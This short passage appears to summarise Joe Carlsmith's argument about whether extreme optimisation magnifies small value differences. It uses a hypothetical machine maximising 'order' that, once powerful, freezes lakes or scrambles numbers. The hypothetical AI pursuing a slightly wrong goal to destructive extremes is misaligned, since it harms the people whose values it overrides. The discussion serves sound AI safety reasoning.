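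Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If so, either extreme optimisation doesn't always magnify small differences into total ones, or people's values would become more alike as they thought about them. He regards the second as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. Either could also apply to some AI systems.

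For most slightly wrong goals, we don't know whether or where they would diverge from what we care about, but we already know some cases where order does. Order and value go together fairly well across the things people normally compare, so a weak machine that tried to increase order might mend vases and shelve books. A stronger one could lower entropy far more by freezing lakes, or produce far more logical depth by scrambling numbers for a million years.
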